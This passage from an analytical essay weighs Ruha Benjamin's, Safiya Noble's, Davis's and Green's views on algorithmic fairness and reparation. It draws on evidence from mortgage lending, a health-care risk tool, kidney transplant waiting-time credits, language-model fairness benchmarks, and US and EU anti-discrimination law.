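| Benjamin | Technologies that reproduce racism while looking objective | Collective refusal, and tools that expose or counter institutional harm | Sometimes, if people build them for that purpose |
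| Noble | Commercial control of information | Regulation and public alternatives | The prior issue is who owns and governs them |
| Davis | Neutrality as the aim of fair machine learning | Algorithms that favour groups institutions have denied resources | Yes, and nobody should use those that cannot |

Davis is the most hopeful of the three about redesigning the algorithm itself. Green questions that hope from a position close to hers.

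### Green's substantive algorithmic fairness

Green agrees with Davis that neutral rules can entrench oppression, but thinks her remedy is still subject to the impossibility results. Separate thresholds satisfy one fairness criterion by giving up another, and he adds that American antidiscrimination law would generally bar them. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, takes its name from the distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, while substantive equality also requires considering whether a social hierarchy produced the differences between people and whether the decision will worsen that hierarchy.

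Green derives two kinds of reform from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. The relational response changes the conditions before the decision. In pretrial justice, this could mean extending access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which can reduce crime. The structural response changes what happens to people after a bad score. A court could detain fewer people, whatever their risk, or offer them support. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and had no rise in reoffending. He also cites a study which found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime.

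In the earlier example of a perfect predictor, 500 of the 1,000 people in one group go to jail and 200 of the 1,000 in another. A structural reform that jailed only a fifth of those flagged would reduce these numbers to 100 and 40. The difference would shrink from 300 people to 60, but the first group's jailing rate would still be 2.5 times the second's. A relational reform that lowered the first group's rate of reoffending to 20% would remove the difference.

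Green says both responses escape the impossibility of fairness, but only the relational response can remove the mathematical conflict, because it can equalise the base rates. Under the structural response, the theorem still applies but the stakes are lower.

In college admissions, reweighting scores to favor disadvantaged applicants changes who gets a fixed number of places, but Green would also improve applicants' earlier schooling and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. He considers algorithms only after choosing the reform, and expects many to be unnecessary or harmful. The ones he considers useful include software that several US states use to clear criminal records faster, and models that direct support to people at high risk of reoffending.

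Green differs from Davis partly in emphasis, since *Algorithmic Reparation* also calls for changes to institutional incentives and power. He is clearer about the order of the work, but his method needs political agreement that he admits may not exist. People disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and he offers no neutral way to settle that disagreement. Even a well-chosen algorithm may not have the intended effect, because judges have responded to existing risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

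### Pricing repair in mortgage lending

*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) applied Davis's proposal to American mortgages. A neutral lending model can reject Black applicants for having little wealth without accounting for why they have so little. The paper cites an estimate that median wealth in 2019 was $184,000 for White people and $23,000 for Black people.

In their first study, So and colleagues examined redlining. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded urban neighbourhoods from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous"). The researchers compared D-grade neighbourhoods with higher-graded ones within 15 kilometres, used statistical matching to make the two sets similar as of 1940, and followed them in census data to 2016. Homes in D-grade neighbourhoods were worth less throughout. In the 1940s, the ten-year return on buying a home there was 16 to 20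 percentage points lower than elsewhere. The gap in returns closed after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and reversed for a time. By 2016, after the foreclosure crisis, it was again about as wide as before the Act.

These comparisons do not prove that the maps caused the differences. The agency that drew the maps refinanced loans for many Black borrowers, while a different body, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), maintained the discriminatory rules on mortgage insurance. For this reason, So and colleagues treat a D grade as a sign of how officials and the property industry saw a neighbourhood. They also acknowledge that the neighbourhoods may have differed in ways the historical data do not capture.

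The second study estimated how much more money rejected Black applicants would need to get their loans approved. Using 2020 mortgage records, So and colleagues trained a model to predict who would get a loan at a prime interest rate. They left out race and gender because lenders are usually not allowed to use them. For each Black applicant the model rejected, they looked for a change that would reverse the decision, a technique called algorithmic recourse. The applicant could borrow a smaller share of the property's value or spend a smaller share of income on debt. For example, if someone asks for $85,000 to buy a $100,000 home and the model would approve a loan of 80% of the value, the applicant needs another $5,000.

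| | Conventional loans | FHA-backed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants denied a prime loan in the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Denials that aid could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Down-payment help, total | $891 million | Could not reverse any denial |
| Down-payment help, average | $41,256 | None |
| Debt relief per month, total | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Debt relief per month, average | $205 | $578 |

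Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 21,600 of the conventional applicants needed down-payment help and about 17,600 needed debt relief, rather than each of them needing both.

So and colleagues then tested an existing policy, the reparations programme in Evanston, Illinois. It is the first government reparations programme of the present movement and offers eligible Black residents $25,000 for housing. In the surrounding county, that sum would have reversed only 500 of 1,843 denials of conventional loans (27%) if applicants had put it towards a down payment. It would have reversed 1,513 of 2,266 denials of FHA-backed loans (67%) if applicants had spent it on debt over two years.

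The estimates leave out credit scores, which are not in the public data, and real lenders each use their own models. So and colleagues treat the estimates as a minimum because they count only people who applied. The records do not contain anyone's total debt, so the monthly figures cannot be used to work out how long the relief would have to last. A family that gets a mortgage may also be unable to keep paying it.

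In this scheme, the lender applies the same race-blind rule to everyone, with no extra weight on anyone's score, and public money changes the applicant's finances. That is closer to Green's relational response than to the hiring model Davis proposed, and it puts a dollar figure on repair, which *Algorithmic Reparation* did not do. The scheme still requires someone to decide who counts as Black. Alex Hanna and co-authors argue that fairness researchers wrongly treat race as a fixed attribute when it is a social category. So and colleagues accept that racial categories are social constructions, but use them because they could not measure the disparity otherwise.

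### Redress and worldmaking

The mortgage study treats reparation mainly as redress, which means identifying a past harm and compensating the people who bear its effects. In 2023 Aurora Zhang distinguished redress from "worldmaking", the view that reparation means building a more just society. Research cited by So and colleagues offers one reason to want more than redress. It suggests that even a large one-time payment might not close the racial wealth gap, because Black and White families accumulate wealth at different rates.

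The two views lead to different designs. A designer working on redress needs evidence of the harm, a rule for who is eligible and a way to calculate the amount. The mortgage model helps calculate the amount, and a city can check the result by counting how many denials its payments would reverse. A designer who takes the worldmaking view would start by asking why a family's existing wealth should decide whether it can own a home. That might lead to a different way of financing housing, without a model of individual applicants. Progress would be harder to measure, because people who agree that redlining was wrong can still disagree about what makes a housing system just.

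## Objections to Davis's argument and the evidence on them

### Do fairness methods always fall short?

Davis's case for reparation depends partly on the failure of fairness techniques. In the abstract of *Algorithmic Reparation*, she and her co-authors write that these techniques "invariably fall short" because they cannot address systemic, intersectional inequality. On a plain reading, one technique that greatly reduced an inequality would refute "invariably", and the health-care tool that Benjamin discussed is a good candidate.

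*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the tool's inputs and scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. The tool did not use race and was roughly calibrated for cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient.

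The researchers then ran the same test on health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

To see how much this mattered for enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve. The researchers also trained new models, again without using race. One that predicted cost selected a group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for one that predicted chronic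 conditions.

This is a serious counterexample to "invariably". The researchers found the bias with a form of calibration, one of the three criteria Davis rejects, and nearly doubled the Black share without giving any patient extra weight for being Black. Davis could fairly reply that the tool had passed the same test when the outcome was cost. Someone first had to decide that the programme existed to treat illness, and that decision cannot be derived from a fairness criterion. Human discretion did not fix the problem either. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised that share to 29.2%.

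Some fairness rules also redistribute openly. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another. If the lender applies demographic parity and makes the same number of loans, each group gets 500, which moves 100 loans to the worse-off group. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argue that courts would probably treat the leading methods of equalising results between groups as affirmative action.

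Davis answers in the rest of the sentence in the abstract that the methods fall short of addressing systemic inequality. But by that standard her proposal falls short too, since she and her co-authors concede in the manuscript of *Algorithmic Reparation* that any algorithmic solution to a social problem is "necessarily partial and incomplete". A more defensible claim would be that reparative algorithms reduce inequality more than fair ones do. Davis and her co-authors leave testing their methods to future work.

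Evidence from language models, the systems behind chatbots, is more favourable to Davis. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard tests) of fairness in these models and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions require distinguishing between groups, and half require treating them alike. One question asks whether a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so a model that treats the two alike answers incorrectly.

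Wang and colleagues scored each model in two ways. Difference awareness is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. If a model correctly distinguishes groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the 1,000 that don't, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75.

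Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on popular older benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased worsened their difference awareness in nearly every case. A model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair.

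These results support Davis's view that a system can look fair by ignoring facts that matter. But the models date from 2024, and the experiment tested prompt instructions rather than training. Some of the answer keys also assume what Davis needs to prove. In one benchmark, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, which a reader who rejects her moral premise would dispute. The factual questions are therefore better evidence. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences also led the models to draw distinctions where they should not have.

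### Who bears the cost of a shifted threshold?

Davis's proposal for criminal justice would raise the risk threshold for Black defendants. The earlier example of conflicting criteria, with its hypothetical group of 1,000 people and 50% base rate, can illustrate the effect. Suppose the court detains everyone the tool flags, and a higher threshold cuts the number of people flagged from 500 to 300.

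| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 90 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 290 |

The change prevents 110 wrongful detentions and releases 90 more people who reoffend. It also lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 18%, close to the other group's 17% in that example, so the reparative threshold has almost exactly the effect that classification parity would require.

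Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how the court weighs the two errors. Suppose each reoffender commits one crime, and the court treats a crime as four times as harmful as a detention. The 90 additional crimes then do as much harm as 360 detentions, which is more than the harm of the 200 detentions avoided. The harms are equal only if detaining a member of this group does 1.8 times the usual harm. Davis and her co-authors do not estimate the extra harm, so their argument is not enough to determine whether this threshold is justified.

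They also say little about the victims of the additional crimes. Where offenders and victims live in the same neighbourhoods, many of those victims would belong to the group the policy aims to protect. Green has a stronger reply, citing a study that found detention has no net effect on crime. If that holds for these defendants, most of the harm from additional crimes would not occur. But the finding would then support detaining fewer people of every race, which is Green's own position, rather than setting separate thresholds.

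American kidney patients have received a kind of repair that is much easier to measure. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), a 1999 equation adjusted Black patients' results based on a false theory about racial differences in creatinine and some studies with few Black participants. The adjustment made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed their transplant referrals.

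The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based formulas for kidney function in July 2022. It began crediting lost waiting time in January 2023, according to a presentation from SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients. A Black candidate qualifies if an old test put kidney function above 20 with the racial adjustment and at 20 or below without it. For example, if a patient joined the list in 2021 but had a 2018 test result of 23 with the adjustment and 19 without it, the hospital can have the waiting time backdated to 2018.

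Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 people seeking kidneys and found that 21,119 candidates had received a credit by June 2025, HealthDay reported. The median gain was 1.7 years, and 7,484 of the credited patients received a transplant during the study. After the policy began, the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. Khazanchi described such measures as "reparative approaches" in Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*.

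Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. The transplant rate for non-Black patients did not change significantly, and an outside commentator took this to suggest that the credit had not harmed them. The study supports a weaker conclusion, because transplants were becoming more common overall, which may have hidden a small harm to other patients.

The credit also reached fewer than a third of Black candidates. Khazanchi suggested that some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had more resources than others to search old records. OPTN (2025) approved changes to the policy that took effect in September 2025.

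This case supports Davis's argument because it shows that an institution can use race to repair a harm nationally, with measurable results. But the harm came from a formula that used race, and the network began by removing that formula. The credit then gave patients the place in the queue they would have had under a race-neutral formula, so the repair still relied on a neutral standard. A court that raises the threshold for Black defendants has no comparable record of how inaccurate each person's score is.

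### US and European law

Much of what Davis proposes is probably illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, or using different cutoffs for different groups. Her proposal to add weight to applications from women would break that rule if a court treated an algorithm's score as an employment test.

Public bodies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Ho and Xiang contrast two Supreme Court decisions about the University of Michigan. The court struck down an undergraduate admissions system that gave underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150, but it allowed the law school to consider race as part of a "holistic" judgement without assigning points. This distinction is hard to apply to algorithms, which have to put a number on every factor.

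The court's 2023 ruling against Harvard ended most of the holistic use of race in admissions that it had still allowed. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, note that the ruling may affect affirmative action more widely, because it makes general statements about the meaning of equal protection. Wang and colleagues argue that the trend does not necessarily rule out difference-aware algorithms, but the legal articles they cite in support, including Ho and Xiang's, predate the ruling.

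Ho and Xiang base their own approach on government contracting cases, in which courts have allowed explicit, numerical preferences where a public body had strong evidence of its own past discrimination. On this reasoning, a city whose discrimination had caused 10 points of a 30-point gap in scores could correct for those 10 points but not for the other 20. In the Harvard ruling, the court still recognised remedying specific, identified violations as a possible justification, so a narrow version of this approach may still be lawful. It would not cover most of what concerns Davis, because she is writing about harm that no single institution caused.

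The law also restricts some uses of protected attributes that have nothing to do with reparation. Ho and Xiang describe a case in which a pension plan charged women more because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court rejected the charge even though the generalisation was true. The same principle could make it legally risky to follow Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to use protected attributes wherever they make a prediction more accurate.

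Federal policy moved further from Davis's position in 2025. An executive order in April directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Under these rules, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without adequate justification. An order in July required agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", and described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that conflicts with that standard. The 1991 Act had written disparate-impact liability into employment law, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The July order covers only government purchases, so it does not regulate a private employer's hiring model.

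European law leaves somewhat more room. EU countries may adopt positive action, meaning measures to redress disadvantage, from targeted advertising to quotas. Weerts and colleagues find, however, that the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about quotas. An employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, but the preference cannot be automatic, and the employer must consider reasons specific to the man that might favor him. The court rejected a policy that allowed a university to hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. If a hiring model scores a woman at 0.90 and a man at 0.92, a judge would also have to decide whether they are equally qualified.

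Weerts and colleagues argue that many adjustments to algorithms are not positive action. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users appeared in recommendations as often as others. The institute answered that the change would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act. A lawyer who calls such a correction a preference has to assume that the data, the model or the decision was neutral before the change. Weerts and colleagues call these assumptions neutrality fallacies.

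This is close to Davis's claim that automation cannot be neutral, but it leads to a different strategy. Davis and her co-authors propose "doing away with fairness" in favour of reparation, while Weerts and colleagues widen the duty not to discriminate so that it requires much of what reparation would. The strategy of Weerts and colleagues is more likely to succeed in court, though it would not obviously protect a model that favoured women after its known errors had been corrected.

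Davis and her co-authors already noted in 2021 that American law often prohibits collecting or using the data that reparation needs, and they argued that lawmakers should rethink policies that ignore identity. Their position is coherent, because a proposal can be illegal and still be just. Literacy tests for voters were once lawful, and people were right to oppose them even then. But Davis also intends her proposal to guide design, and an engineer who followed it today could expose an employer to a lawsuit.

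### Who is owed repair, and by whom?

A reparative algorithm needs a list of the groups it will favour, and intersectionality makes that list hard to complete. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, sets out a dilemma for researchers who want equal results across every combination of protected attributes. With n two-valued attributes there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so 30 attributes produce more than a billion. Most would contain almost nobody, and a rule that protected all of them would in effect protect individuals and no longer focus on women of colour. If researchers stop subdividing earlier, they have to choose which groups count, and any choice could be called arbitrary.

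Some computer scientists consider only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong objects that oppression is one reason a group may be small in the data. A system may also not record a group at all, as with airport body scanners that require staff to select "male" or "female" before screening a nonbinary passenger. Kong therefore treats the choice of relevant groups as political as well as statistical.

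Kong criticises parity rather than reparation, and shares Davis's view that equal selection rates can be unjust. If 30 White men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme that admits a third of its applicants, parity requires admitting one of the Black women. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three.

But Davis's hiring model faces the same dilemma, since she and her co-authors want it to correct for intersections of age, race, ability and "other relevant variables". They propose involving affected communities, which would give the choice of variables more legitimacy but leave it just as open to dispute, because a community left off the list might also have been left out of the discussion.

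Scoring people by race could also reinforce the idea that racial categories are natural. Wang and colleagues warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation makes the differences between them seem fixed and legitimate. The kidney formula did this for more than two decades by building a mistaken belief about Black bodies into routine laboratory results. Davis and her co-authors share this concern. They regard categories as products of unequal institutions, and they see exposing false claims about the nature of groups as one purpose of intersectionality.

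A later user of the database would see only a field marked "race" and a weight attached to it, and might not use them for the good purpose originally intended. The kidney credit limits this danger by combining race with a documented error in the patient's own record. A general bonus for group membership has no such limit, and it would go even to members whom the original injustice had barely affected.

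The hardest question is who owes the repair. In ordinary legal use, reparation requires a wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* that a Black veteran may proceed with a claim that the United Network for Organ Sharing, which has long managed the waiting list, delayed his transplant by inflating his kidney scores. His case comes close to meeting these requirements because he can name an organisation, a formula and a period of delay.

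Reparation is built around particular wrongs and the parties responsible for them, but structural injustice often has neither. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Kong quotes, located oppression in "unquestioned norms, habits, and symbols" and in the ordinary behaviour of well-meaning people. Young and the political theorist Catherine Lu therefore doubted that reparation was the right response to structural harm. Young preferred a forward-looking responsibility to change an unjust system, shared by everyone who takes part in it.

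In a footnote in *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis and her co-authors accept that the legal idea of reparation fits structural harm poorly, but conclude that the idea should change, because harms are often diffuse and people still suffer them. This is a good reason to want redress where no court could identify a culprit, but it does not explain how to divide the burden. A man who loses a job because a model added weight to other applications may have wronged nobody, and he would lose far more than others who benefited from the same history. Paying for repair with public money, as in the mortgage study, would spread the cost among taxpayers and fit Young's idea of shared responsibility better than a weight in a hiring score.
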